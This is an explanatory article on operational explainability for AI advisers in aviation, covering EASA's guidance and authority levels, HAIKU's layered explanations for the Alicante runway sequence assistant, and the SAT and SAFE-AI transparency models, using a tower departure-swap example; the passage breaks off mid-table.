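# Operational Explainability for AI Advisers: What Operators, Supervisors and Novices Need to Be Told

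## What operational explainability means and who needs it

Operational explainability is the part of explainable artificial intelligence (AI) that concerns the people who use an AI system in their daily work, rather than those who build, certify or investigate it. It matters most for AI advisers, which recommend an assessment or an action to a person who remains responsible for the decision. For example, an airport tower controller has a queue of departing aircraft, and her AI adviser recommends swapping the second and third. Both are already taxiing, the order will soon be hard to change, and she has a few seconds to accept the swap or keep the current order.

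The swap may be a good one, perhaps because the third aircraft is about to lose its departure slot and the second has time to spare. Or the adviser's data may include a slot time that went out of date two minutes ago. The recommendation looks the same on the screen in both cases. Operational explainability is about what else the controller should be able to see, in how much detail, and whether she should see it before or after she decides.

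### EASA's definition and its counterpart

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines operational explainability in Issue 2 of its AI concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). It is the capability to give end users "understandable, reliable and relevant information" about how an AI application arrives at its results, in the right detail and at the right time. EASA uses the word "explanation" only for the information itself.

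Its counterpart, development explainability, serves engineers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators. EASA introduces the two in almost identical words, but only the operational version mentions timing. Engineers want to know which inputs cause which outputs, where the model stops performing well and whether the training data are biased. Investigators want to reconstruct an accident, so EASA asks manufacturers to record enough data to rebuild the sequence of inputs and outputs and to find the moment when cooperation between person and machine degraded. These people want a lot of technical detail and usually have time to study it. The tower controller has no time to study that detail and no use for it. EASA intends her kind of explanation to build trust, help her anticipate the system's behaviour, and help her understand its decisions and actions.

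Trust fits awkwardly on that list. EASA itself notes that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not raise trust in the system, and that explanation is only one of many influences on trust, along with experience, training and the system's predictability. An explanation that leads the controller to reject a swap based on an old slot time is useful even if she trusts the adviser less afterwards.

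### Operators, supervisors and novices

The controller is an operator, someone who acts on the advice during the work, as a pilot or a clinician does. She must decide whether to accept a recommendation now. Often she has already planned a different order, so she wants to know why the new one is better. *A User-Centered Ontology for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Bernard, Perello-March and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Airbus staff, gives a similar example from the cockpit. An assistant offers Bordeaux, Toulouse or Agen as diversion airports. The pilot asks why it ranks Bordeaux above Toulouse, and "to save fuel" answers his question. The paper also gives an example of a true statement that explains nothing: the aeroplane turns right because its designers made it capable of turning right.

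A supervisor oversees operators and reviews their decisions, often afterwards. In the case of the swap, the supervisor wants to know whether accepting it was reasonable given what the controller could see at the time, and whether similar swaps keep going wrong. EASA includes the control room supervisor in its audience for operational explainability, along with controllers and flight crew, but its objectives do not separate the supervisor's needs from the controller's. A supervisor reviewing last week's traffic needs something close to the investigator's record, in a form that a non-engineer can read.

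A novice wants to know how anyone would get from the traffic picture to the recommendation. Novices may be new to the work, to the adviser, or to both. A trainee controller may not know why departure order matters. A controller with twenty years in the tower and two days with the adviser knows why, but has not yet learned when the adviser tends to be wrong.

### Situation awareness and reliance

Human-factors researchers call the picture that an operator has to maintain while working situation awareness. Mica Endsley's standard account divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the tower, perception is seeing that two aircraft are on the taxiway and that one has a slot time. Understanding is realising that this aircraft will miss its slot if the order stays the same. Projection is working out where the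 displaced aircraft will be in three minutes and whether it will block an arrival. The bare instruction to swap provides none of these. A controller who follows a long run of such instructions may keep the traffic moving and still be poorly prepared when the adviser fails.

Bernard and colleagues also take from Endsley a distinction between explainability and transparency. Explainability in this narrower sense covers the reasons for a past action or recommendation, while transparency covers what the system is doing now and will do shortly. Both can support situation awareness, but they compete for the same screen space and the same few seconds of attention.

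An operator who misjudges an AI adviser can accept wrong advice (overreliance) or reject correct advice (underreliance). EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, warns of the corresponding attitudes, over-trust and under-trust. Trust is how the operator feels about the system, but only reliance, which is what she does with its advice, affects what the aircraft does.

The acceptance rate alone does not show whether a controller relies on an adviser too much or too little. Suppose an adviser makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them sound, and the controller accepts 90. If she rejects the ten bad ones, her reliance is perfect. If she rejects ten good ones instead, she has accepted all ten bad ones, so there are ten cases of underreliance and ten of overreliance at the same acceptance rate. An explanation that only makes people accept more recommendations would reduce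 underreliance but increase overreliance.

### How much authority the AI has

How much explanation an operator needs depends partly on who decides and who acts. EASA sorts AI systems on a scale from 1A to 3B.

| Level | Division of authority | Explanation for the end user, according to EASA |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | The AI improves the information; the person decides and acts | Nothing beyond existing interface rules |
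| 1B, cognitive assistance | The AI helps with the choice; the person decides and acts | Enough to support the decision |
| 2A, cooperation | The AI carries out pre-assigned tasks under the person's oversight | Enough to cooperate, weighed against the mental effort of reading it |
| 2B, collaboration | Person and AI share a goal and can reallocate tasks as they go | Enough to negotiate and argue about the plan |
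| 3A, advanced automation with a human safeguard | The AI decides and acts; the person can override | Enough to override when necessary |
| 3B, advanced automation without supervision | No end user takes part | None during operation |

Explanation therefore matters from 1B to 3A. The tower swap belongs at 1B, where EASA's examples include an improved final approach sequence and a recommended diversion. Some prototypes go further. The remote-tower assistant described in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. At 1B, an explanation has to inform a choice that the controller has yet to make. At higher levels, it increasingly has to help her notice that the system is doing something she should stop. At 3A, she may not know what led up to the problem, because she is no longer watching all the time.

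EASA has since added a Level 0 for systems that gather and analyse information without direct contact with an end user, so operational explainability hardly applies to them.

### What EASA asks of an explanation

Issue 2 sets ten objectives for operational explainability (EXP-10 to EXP-19) for the "applicant", the company seeking approval. The company must first identify the need for explanation for each relevant output. It then has to make the explanation clear and relevant. Under EASA's demanding test of relevance (EXP-12), the person who receives the explanation must be able to use it to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate, so a reassuring message that gives her no means of catching a bad swap would fail.

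EASA suggests what such an explanation might contain:

- the goal behind the action or decision
- the assumptions and context of the system's training
- its usual way of reasoning, including the weight of each factor
- the features of the situation that it took into account
- any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk
- the sources of its data

In the cockpit example for the last item, two pilots can get weather information from different sources with different reliability, so each needs to know which source the other used. Nobody could read all six items in a few seconds, and EASA offers them as a first set of candidates, not as a list to display in full.

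Under EXP-13, the company should consider the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system when deciding how detailed explanations should be. EASA expects a novice to need more detail or advice than an experienced user, but does not distinguish between people new to the work and people new to the AI. It wants explanations to be concise in urgent situations, and they can be fuller when workload is low. The designer may fix the level of detail in advance, users may set it beforehand, or the system may adapt it to the situation within the designer's limits.

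The guidance on trust is less convincing. EASA reasons that a user who trusts the system may accept a less detailed explanation, while one with low trust may ask for more. This plausibly describes what people request, but a system designed around it would give the users most exposed to overreliance the least information for checking its output.

Separate objectives cover timing. Under EXP-15, the company should decide when explanations become available, based on urgency, the user's needs and the effect on the operation. Under EXP-16, users must be able to get an explanation, or more detail, on request. Some explanation also happens before the shift, when operators learn in training how the system works and can then interpret its behaviour later without an on-screen message. EASA calls this "latent explainability".

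During operation, EASA wants crews to be informed before an action that affects how the operation proceeds. If an AI system can lower an aircraft's landing gear, for example, the crew should know beforehand, because the gear changes the aircraft's performance and lowering it unexpectedly could startle them. The more the information concerns short-term tactics, the more EASA wants it in advance. But EASA also writes that a real-time explanation is neither needed nor useful in a time-critical situation, and lists this among the cases for explaining afterwards.

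Both pieces of advice apply to the tower swap. It is tactical, which is a reason to explain it first, and urgent, which is a reason to explain it later. EASA wrote its timing scheme largely around the AI system's own decisions and actions, where a later explanation can still update the operator's picture. With an adviser at 1B, the decision that matters is the controller's, and an explanation that arrives after she has accepted the swap cannot help her make that decision. It can still help her with the next decision, or help the supervisor.

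EXP-17, the shortest of the objectives and possibly the hardest to meet, requires the company to ensure that the explanation is valid. EASA describes how a company might show compliance with most of the surrounding objectives, but not with this one. A clear, brief and well-timed explanation could therefore satisfy the guidance EASA does give while stating a reason that had no part in producing the recommendation. Researchers call the missing property faithfulness, meaning the degree to which an explanation states what actually produced the output.

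The remaining objectives deal with the system's limits. Users should have training and procedures for when the system reports low confidence or conditions it was not designed for, and they should learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them. In the tower, a warning that the slot data are ten minutes old may be more useful than an explanation of how the adviser ranked the aircraft.

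### Where the rules stand

These objectives are not yet binding. EASA published Issue 2 in March 2024 as guidance in anticipation of later rules, and described the objectives as neither definitive nor detailed. Formal rulemaking began on 10 November 2025, when EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. On its page for the notice, EASA describes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that are meant to apply across aviation eventually.

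EASA planned to issue a second notice in 2026 that would write the general framework into the regulations for each aviation domain (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, 2025). EASA's paper for the September 2026 Kuala Lumpur conference lists the agency's recent work but does not mention a second notice, so the framework had probably not yet been linked to the existing rules.

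EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It described the draft as extending the guidance to Level 3 and to further techniques, including reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. The blogger mefby summarises the opening chapters in *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) and reports that the draft still separates operational from development explainability.

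Air traffic control has fewer rules on human factors in equipment design than the cockpit does, so explainability rules for the tower adviser would have little to build on. Certification rules for large aeroplanes already require manufacturers to design flight decks that limit crew error and help crews manage the errors that remain. EASA found no equivalent in the EU regulation on air traffic management, which covers matters such as fatigue and stress but does not require human-factors work in equipment design.

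Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations or people using them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems effectively, which includes being able to interpret outputs, override them and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. Neither article specifies what a controller's screen should show.

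Both articles belong to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, the part to which NPA 2025-07 responds. They apply to aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that rule-makers must take that section's requirements into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components. The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that the Act's high-risk duties have been delayed and now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The relevant date for a tower adviser is when aviation's own rules take effect, and EASA has not finished them.

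Kirwan makes the stronger claim that the Act currently rules out large language models in safety-critical systems because they hallucinate, that is, produce plausible falsehoods. The Act contains no such ban. It prohibits certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, rather than types of model, and its recitals expressly allow for general-purpose AI as a component of high-risk systems. EASA does not treat language models as banned either. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (2025), a presentation by an EASA representative, lists them among the techniques that require guidance, and mefby reports that Proposed Issue 3 brings them into scope, with strict limits on how critical their function may be. Kirwan could fairly have said in 2025 that aviation had no settled route for approving them. The status of language models matters for explainability because they can give a fluent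 account of their reasons even when that account is false.

### Three views of what operators need

Designers and researchers who accept EASA's definition can still disagree about what to build. One view is that explanations should be layered, with a headline the controller can read in seconds and the reasoning and data sources underneath for anyone who has the time and the need. A second is that the AI's aims and current state should always be visible, so that the operator rarely has to ask for an explanation. A third is that explanations probably do little to improve decisions, and that people should instead be given ways to check the advice and a record of how often it has been right. Supporters of these views also disagree about how much anyone can take in under time pressure, whether experts, novices and supervisors need different things, and how to find out what people need when what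 they ask for may not help them. Another disagreement is about whether an AI adviser can truthfully describe its tactical goal, such as saving a departure slot, and the strategic goal behind it, such as keeping the whole afternoon's traffic on schedule.

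## The case for layered explanations: headline, reasoning, data sources

A tower controller with a few seconds to accept a swap wants to know why her AI adviser recommends it. She may still want to know an hour later, when the taxiway is empty, and the supervisor who reviews the swap the next morning will want to know too. An explanation of fixed length would suit at most one of these occasions. Supporters of layered explanations conclude that the system should store a full explanation of each recommendation and show only the top layer until someone asks for more. Interface designers call this progressive disclosure.

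A full account of every recommendation is easy to store, but the controller's attention is limited and nobody can tell in advance which detail she will need. Seeing an out-of-date slot time would expose one bad swap, while seeing a wrong assumption about taxi time would expose another. If the designer permanently displays only one detail, other faults stay hidden, but the controller has no time to read everything. If she can choose for herself, she will probably ask for details when a recommendation surprises her, and so spend her reading time on recommendations she has some reason to doubt.

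Suppose the adviser changes the order of aircraft 20 times in a busy hour. The controller would spend just over three minutes if she read a ten-second explanation each time, and 20 minutes if she read a one-minute explanation each time. If she read the short one every time and the long one only for the three changes that puzzled her, she would spend a little over six minutes.

Layers also let people change how much they read as they gain experience. A controller who is new to the adviser might open the reasoning behind every swap in her first week and behind hardly any a year later. Bernard and colleagues describe how users build a mental model of an AI system as a dialogue between user and system, which fits explanation on request better than a fixed message. If the system stored its explanation when it recommended the swap, the supervisor can also see what the controller could have read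 at the time, without having to reconstruct it.

### The HAIKU requirements

HAIKU, an EU research project, turned this view into requirements and prototypes for aviation. It ran from September 2022 to the end of August 2025, according to *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, its entry in TRIMIS, the European Commission's transport research database. The project's partners worked on six AI assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports.

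Barry Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, a product of the project, contains 165 requirements in the form of questions for a design team. Thirteen of them concern explainability, and Kirwan prints five of those, as items 24 to 28 of an extract:

- Item 24: the user can query the information or decision through an explanation function.
- Item 25: the explanation covers how the system derived its advice, in the user's operational terms.
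- Item 26: the explanation has several levels of abstraction. They cover the AI's goals and reasoning, any relevant history and the key data sources, so that the user can judge whether the advice suits the situation and learn how far to trust the AI.
- Item 27: the AI can explain its current goal, and its longer-term strategy if it has one.
- Item 28: the user can view the data that the AI used and the data that it ignored, such as anomalies or outliers.

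In the tower, an explanation in "operational terms" is a sentence such as "the arriving aircraft is faster than expected", whereas an engineer might want a list of model inputs and their weights. Item 26 condenses the layered view into a single requirement. Kirwan links this requirement to research on organisations that run hazardous operations with few accidents, where staff tend to resist simplified explanations of what is going on. A one-line headline simplifies, so the levels beneath it have to supply what it leaves out.

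Item 28 goes further than EASA's suggestion that an explanation might include data sources. An adviser may discard an odd radar reading as an outlier. That may be correct, or the reading may be the first sign that an arriving aircraft is breaking off its landing. A list of the data the adviser used would look the same in both cases.

Kirwan assembled the requirements in four steps. He first chose which AI to cover: machine-learning assistants for pilots and controllers. He then reviewed seven decades of human-factors research, from early lists of what people and machines each do well to later studies of complacency with automation, and noted what AI might change. Next, he turned the gaps into questions that a design team can answer with evidence, drawing on the AI Act, EASA's guidance and an existing assessment process for European air traffic management. Finally, he tried the questions out.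 He concedes that the historical review is somewhat subjective, since it reflects his own four decades in the field. The questions cover eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness, and 51 of them are shared with EASA's guidance.

The trials took place between December 2023 and January 2025, with the teams behind two cockpit assistants and one tower assistant. A review typically took a full day. The teams answered every question with yes, no, not applicable or to be decided, and justified each answer in writing. The review of one cockpit assistant, which helps a startled pilot recover, produced 27 issues for the designers to consider. Kirwan reports that all three teams found the process useful and even provocative.

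The list can therefore prompt design changes. However, a yes on the form does not show that an assistant satisfying items 24 to 28 leads to better decisions, because the form records the review team's opinion of its own assistant. For example, the tower team answered yes to whether at least some operational explainability was possible. Its reasons were that controllers had basic needs, such as knowing that an aircraft was approaching too fast or too slowly, and that the team considered the explanations sufficient.

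### Construal level theory and the six layers

Item 26 leaves open how many levels an explanation should have and what belongs in each. HAIKU's designers took their answer from construal level theory, which the psychologists Trope and Liberman set out in a 2003 article. Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025) describe the theory and how they applied it in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*. According to the theory, people think about distant things abstractly, in terms of general features and goals, and about near things concretely, in terms of details. Someone going on holiday next year might think about resting by the sea, but the day before leaving they think about their passport and the taxi at six. Distance can mean distance in time or space, social distance from other people, or how unlikely an event seems.

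In 2022, McDermott and Folds applied the theory to military command-and-control displays. In their model, as Venditti and colleagues summarise it, information about a past event comes in six layers. Each layer includes the one above it and takes longer to absorb. The last column of the table matches these layers to the headline, reasoning and data-source levels.

| Layer | What it adds | Reading time | Level of explanation |
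|---|---|---|---|
| 1, executive summary | The outcome and the key indicators that show it | About 10 seconds | Headline |
| 2, executive mission review | The main causes | About 30 seconds | Headline |
| 3, mission summary | The full causal model and its most important paths | About 5 minutes | Reasoning |
| 4, mission brief | The full measurement model behind the causal model | About 30 minutes | Between reasoning and data sources |
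| 5, mission plan or report | The step-by-step history of all measurements | About 60 minutes | Data sources |
| 6, mission details | All the anomalies and alternatives considered | Over 60 minutes | Data sources, with rejected alternatives |

The headline needs the top two layers, because the first gives the outcome but not the cause. McDermott and Folds leave the alternatives until the sixth layer, which comes more than an hour into the reading. That may suit a commander with a mission report, but a controller needs to know within seconds why the adviser rejected her own planned order. Kirwan notes that users may want to know why the AI suggested one course of action over others, and that designers need ways to show this. If a designer kept the six layers in their original sequence, no operator would reach one of the most useful pieces of information.

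Construal level theory supports the layered design less than one might expect. According to the theory, people think about near things in concrete detail. Yet the design gives the least detail to the controller, who is dealing with two aircraft on the taxiway below the tower, and the most to a supervisor who looks back the next day. A short headline is justified because the controller has only ten seconds. That justification does not depend on psychological distance, and experiments that support the theory would not show that the layers work.

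### How the Intelligent Sequence Assistant works

HAIKU applied the theory to all six of its assistants, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 1* in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. Venditti and colleagues single out the Intelligent Sequence Assistant as the best example. It recommends the order in which arriving and departing aircraft should use the single runway at Alicante, Spain.

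The assistant receives each flight's callsign, aircraft type, wake turbulence category and parking stand. For departures, it also receives the take-off slot or the estimated time of leaving the stand. It receives each flight's position, track and airspeed every second, and registers the state of the runway and events such as clearances, landings and take-offs. The user can adjust the preset value for the required time between consecutive flights.

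A machine-learning model estimates how many seconds remain until each arriving aircraft lands. It is a regression model built with XGBoost, which adds together many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. Kirwan mentions that the predictions are based on a database of tens of thousands of landings in varied conditions.

An optimiser combines the landing estimates with taxi and pushback times and looks for the order that gets the last aircraft on or off the runway soonest. It uses mixed-integer linear programming, an established method for finding the best of many arrangements under fixed constraints. Controllers at Alicante provided the input for those constraints.

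The optimiser runs again as the situation changes, and sometimes successive runs put the aircraft in a different order. The difference needs no explanation if an aircraft has just landed or taken off, or if the controller has just intervened. It does need one if, for example, an arriving aircraft has changed speed unexpectedly, or a departing aircraft has started its engines and entered the calculation. Hand-written rules then generate the explanation from text templates, with no wording produced by the landing model or the optimiser.

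Kirwan describes the same assistant as based on a neural network, but Venditti and colleagues' account is more specific and probably accurate. The difference matters for explanation because engineers can write out in full the objective and constraints that people gave an optimiser, but would have to infer the corresponding facts about a neural network from its behaviour.

### A swap at each level

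Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) give an example in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*. A Ryanair flight is due to land, followed by a KLM take-off and then a British Airways landing. The British Airways flight comes in faster than expected, which leaves too little time for the KLM take-off. The assistant moves British Airways up to second place and KLM down to third.

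The controller sees the order as magenta numbers on her electronic strips, the on-screen version of the paper slips that controllers used to track flights. When the order changes, the numbers change and arrows mark the move. There are four levels of information behind the numbers. In the table, the level 2 wording follows Venditti and colleagues' templates for a swap between the first two aircraft. The clock times and the details at levels 3 and 4 are illustrative.

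| Level | Contents | Target reading time | What the controller or supervisor reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before and during operations | Overview of expected traffic | Under 5 seconds | The expected arrivals and departures, with nothing about the swap |
| 2, during operations | Adds the new order and a brief explanation | Under 10 seconds | For British Airways: "Expected time to use the runway: 14:06. 2' before KLM". For KLM: "Expected time to use the runway: 14:08. New #2: BAW" |
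| 3, during operations | Adds the data and steps that led to the change | Under 1 minute | The British Airways flight's speed and new landing estimate, the KLM flight's taxi time and the required gap |
| 4, after operations | Adds a log of all changes in the session | 1 to 5 minutes | The swap as one entry on a timeline |

The controller reaches level 2 by moving the pointer over an aircraft's number and level 3 by clicking on it. Level 4 is for supervisors' reviews, for training and for briefing the next shift.

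HAIKU's designers started from McDermott and Folds's six layers and removed those that controllers found unnecessary in an early session. They also cut the reading time from about 30 seconds to under 10 seconds at level 2, and from about five minutes to under one minute at level 3. Level 1 contains no recommendation to explain, so the headline is at level 2. Reasoning and data sources share level 3, so a controller has less than a minute to read both.

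The assistant does well on the first three of the five explainability items. The controller can query the advice, and the explanations come at several levels and give her callsigns and runway times instead of model weights. The assistant does less well on items 27 and 28, because Venditti and colleagues describe no level at which she can read its goal or see which data it ignored. The assistant may not have a longer-term strategy to report, but it does have a goal, since the optimiser works towards one.

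### Whether the headline gives a reason

The level 2 template gives no reason for a change, although Venditti and colleagues describe it as giving the main one and expect controllers to use it more than any other level. It gives expected runway times, which are the optimiser's output. A controller who asks why British Airways is now second learns only that it will land at 14:06 and KLM will depart at 14:08, which restates the new order as times.

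The designers considered several variations and chose this wording because it was the simplest and most concise. It also has some value as a check, because if the controller can see on the radar that the British Airways flight cannot land by 14:06, she has caught an error. A runway time therefore partly meets EASA's test of relevance. But it does not help her detect that the adviser is using an out-of-date slot time, because a departure at 14:08 looks equally plausible whether or not the slot is current.

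Kirwan and colleagues' 2024 account of the same assistant includes the explanation that the KLM flight's take-off window is now too small because the British Airways flight has sped up. A short version of that cause, such as "BAW faster than expected", would take about a second to read, so brevity is a weak reason to leave it out. The designers may have dropped the cause between the two papers, or the papers may describe different parts of the display.

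A better argument is that stating a cause truthfully is harder than stating a time. Suppose the KLM flight needs a gap of 120 seconds and has 135. The British Airways flight then gains ten seconds, and the KLM flight's estimated taxi time grows by ten. The gap shrinks to 115 seconds and the order changes, although either event alone would have left enough room. A rule that checks first for changes in the speed of arriving aircraft would produce "BAW faster than expected". That is true but incomplete, and it omits the useful fact that a quicker taxi by the KLM crew would restore the original order.

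Hand-written rules can also miss the cause. The landing model combines its inputs across many decision trees, and its estimate may shift for a reason that no rule-writer thought of. A rule based on speed might then wrongly give a small, irrelevant change in speed as the cause. Engineers could guard against this by rerunning the calculation with the earlier value of each suspect input and seeing which one restores the old order. Venditti and colleagues do not describe such a check. Without one, the safest template is the runway time, which is always faithful to the optimiser because it is the optimiser's answer.

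### When the controller has to ask

Progressive disclosure works only if the controller asks at the right moments. She will ask about a swap that looks odd, but a swap based on an old slot time may look ordinary. If it does, she reads the headline and accepts the swap without seeing the fact that would have stopped her. Supporters of layering can reply that the headline should carry a warning whenever the data are old or the system's confidence is low. That is sensible, but it gives up some of the original idea, because the designer is again deciding what the controller must see. Kirwan's requirements do not go that far on uncertainty, since item 19 covers uncertainty estimates only "upon request".

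Asking for more explanation also takes time, and this assistant puts its new sequence into effect if the controller does nothing for a short period. Kirwan places it at EASA's level 2A for that reason. He does not give the length of the period, but he says controllers see only a single line of explanation because they have little time to accept or reject advice. The level 3 explanation can take up to a minute to read, so the change might go through while a controller is still reading it to settle a doubt. The designers could make the countdown stop whenever someone opens an explanation, but the aircraft would keep moving while she read it.

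Controllers told the HAIKU team that they would probably use the assistant when workload was high rather than all the time, partly to keep their own skills fresh. Venditti and colleagues expect controllers to read only the new order and the short explanation during peaks, and to open the deeper levels in calmer periods. If both are right, controllers will have time for level 3 mainly when they are not using the assistant. They could still review earlier changes during a lull, which would help them learn how the assistant behaves, but level 3 would then have little influence on the decisions it was meant to support.

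Layering is more likely to work where decisions take longer. HAIKU's diversion assistant, for example, helps airline crews with a choice that can take them 12 to 15 minutes unaided, which leaves them time to ask questions.

### What HAIKU tested

The reading times in the sequence assistant's design, such as "under 10 seconds", are targets that the designers adapted from McDermott and Folds's figures for use in the tower. None of the three HAIKU papers on the assistant reports how long controllers took to read an explanation, how often they opened level 3, or whether any explanation helped a controller to reject a bad sequence.

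The papers' findings come mostly from early sessions. The first round of validation was complete by February 2024, and the designers used simple prototypes. Controllers wanted different amounts of detail in different traffic, which supports the basic idea of layering. But Kirwan and colleagues report that users found the function and organisation of some explanation levels unclear, and that some participants missed the arrows that mark a change of order. The missed arrows are more worrying for progressive disclosure, because a controller who has not noticed a change will not ask about it.

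Later simulations went better. Kirwan writes that pilots and controllers did not over-trust the assistant and noticed its mistakes, which usually came from errors in its database. He adds that they knew the assistants were prototypes. People who expect faults look for them, so we can learn little from these sessions about how closely the same controllers would check an assistant that had been right every day for a year.

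Venditti and colleagues planned a final validation with a more realistic prototype and expected it to confirm that the design was robust. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* lists a second validation report among HAIKU's deliverables, covering everything after the first round. The papers that describe the explanation levels came out before the project ended, so they provide evidence only that controllers liked the idea and designers could build it.

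The assistant is still a research prototype. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) uses it as its worked example and places it at technology readiness level 5 to 6 out of 9, the stage at which developers test prototypes in realistic simulations. The paper uses a prototype because no AI system with a medium level of automation is yet in use in aviation operations, and it describes the insights at this stage as qualitative.

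A stronger test would plant faulty sequences in a simulation and compare controllers who see all the levels with those who see only the order and the runway time. If the levels work, the first group should reject more of the faulty sequences without rejecting more of the good ones. Recruiting enough controllers is feasible. *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025), from the French civil aviation university ENAC, reports that 17 expert controllers took part in a simulated remote-tower trial of transparency and explainability in March 2025.

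### Problems that more detail cannot solve

Kirwan and colleagues also worked through several scenarios to find weaknesses in the sequence assistant. In one, a flight school begins training flights without notice. The new aircraft appear on the radar but have no electronic strips, so the assistant does not include them in its sequence. Every level of explanation would accurately describe the aircraft in the calculation but omit the new ones. Showing ignored data, as item 28 requires, would help only if the assistant had received the data. The controller has to notice the missing aircraft herself by comparing the sequence with the radar.

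In another scenario, one controller takes over from another while the assistant is changing the order. The incoming controller has to form a picture of the traffic at once. The level 4 log contains the recent history but takes one to five minutes to read. Kirwan and colleagues concluded that the outgoing controller's handover checklist should include a short briefing about the assistant. The outgoing controller can then supply the headline and answer questions about it.

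The most serious scenario is a lost connection between the assistant and the controller's display. The sequence on the screen stops updating, and the controller gets no sign of the change. The old order and runway times still agree with each other, so she has no reason to open another level, and doing so would only give her more out-of-date information. Kirwan and colleagues concluded that controllers must always be able to tell the state of the system and its connection. The later design shows the connection status on the electronic strips, where the controller can see it without asking.

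## The case for keeping the AI's aims and state in view

The Alicante strips show the sequence assistant's connection status, but controllers have to ask for most other information about it. Many human-factors researchers want operators in fast work to be able to see at all times what an AI system is trying to do, what it plans next, how far it has got and where it may be wrong. In their view, an explanation requested after the advice arrives will often come too late.

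### Reading before the advice arrives

With a continuous display, a controller can do much of her reading before a recommendation appears. Suppose her screen has shown for three minutes that the adviser is trying to protect departure slots and that the third aircraft will miss its slot by one minute. When the adviser recommends a swap, she is not surprised, and she has already had three minutes to notice that the slot time is out of date.

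This view came from experience with cockpit automation. Airliners gained computers that could fly most of a route and switch flight modes by themselves. Pilots sometimes noticed a switch only when the aircraft climbed or descended unexpectedly, which researchers called an automation surprise. Charles Billings, a NASA researcher, concluded in the early 1990s that each part of a system must know the intent of the others. Pilots cannot judge whether the autopilot is doing the right thing unless they know its aim.

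Designers of other control rooms have adopted similar ideas. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), which covers tests in a nuclear power plant simulator, calls it a long-held principle that operators should be able to observe directly what the automation is responsible for, what it can do, what its goals are and what effects it is having.

Supporters can also point to research on situation awareness. The National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022), a chapter of a report by a US expert committee, cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. This is a good reason to help operators stay aware, but it does not show whether giving them more information about the AI does so.

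### The agent transparency model

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, set out which information a display should contain. They wrote about "agents", meaning robots and software that pursue goals with some independence. Their model, usually shortened to SAT, has three levels:

- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing, including its current state, its goals, its progress and the actions it proposes.
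- Level 2 covers why, including its reasoning and the constraints it took into account, such as fuel, terrain or the drawbacks of the alternatives.
- Level 3 covers what to expect, including the predicted outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty of the prediction.

The levels correspond to Endsley's perception, understanding and projection. In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues treat theirs as separate aspects of transparency that a designer can combine as needed. They suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action (level 1) and its projected outcome (level 3). For the tower swap, the message might be "Swap 2 and 3: third aircraft departs one minute before its slot expires at 14:10". A controller who has just heard that the slot has moved to 14:30 could catch the error from that line, but one who has not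 heard would need to see how old the slot time is.

Text describing all three levels would fill a screen, so Chen and colleagues recommend graphics. One of their examples is a display for an operator who supervises several unmanned vehicles. A larger icon means that a vehicle can reach the target sooner, and a more solid icon means that its equipment suits the task better. If the agent sends a distant vehicle, the operator can see at a glance from the icons that the nearest one lacks the right equipment.

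They also object to relying only on drill-down menus, because the figures disappear when the operator leaves the menu and she has to remember them while she decides. The same objection applies to the explanations the Alicante assistant gives on request.

Chen and colleagues want operators to more often accept good advice and reject bad advice, and a designer can measure both. Like EASA, they do not expect better information to always raise trust.

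### SAFE-AI and the tower swap

In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) also derived three levels of explanation from Endsley. Level 1 explains what an AI system did or is doing, level 2 explains why, and level 3 explains what it will do next or would do if circumstances changed. SAFE-AI covers classifiers and other machine-learning systems as well as agents that plan.

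Chen and colleagues begin with the agent and list what its display should reveal, whereas Sanneman and Shah begin with the person's task, work out which decisions it involves, and include only the information those decisions require. In their example, a rover searches another planet for signs of water while an engineer looks after it and a scientist plans its research. The engineer needs to know the battery level (level 1), the power required to reach the next site (level 2) and whether the battery will last for the trip and the work there (level 3). The scientist needs different information. A skilled engineer might work out the level 3 answer from the other two, but Sanneman and Shah want the system to state it when the calculation is too complex or time is short.

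The table applies both frameworks to the tower swap, with illustrative details. In the current order, the second aircraft would depart at 14:09 and the third at 14:11, after its slot expires at 14:10.

| Level | Agent transparency model (SAT) | SAFE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aim: keep all departure slots. Proposal: third aircraft goes ahead of second | Proposal: third aircraft goes ahead of second. Input: slot expires at 14:10, last updated 14:02 |
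| 2 | In the current order, the third aircraft misses its slot by one minute. The second has no slot to lose | The same reason, with the aim of keeping all slots |
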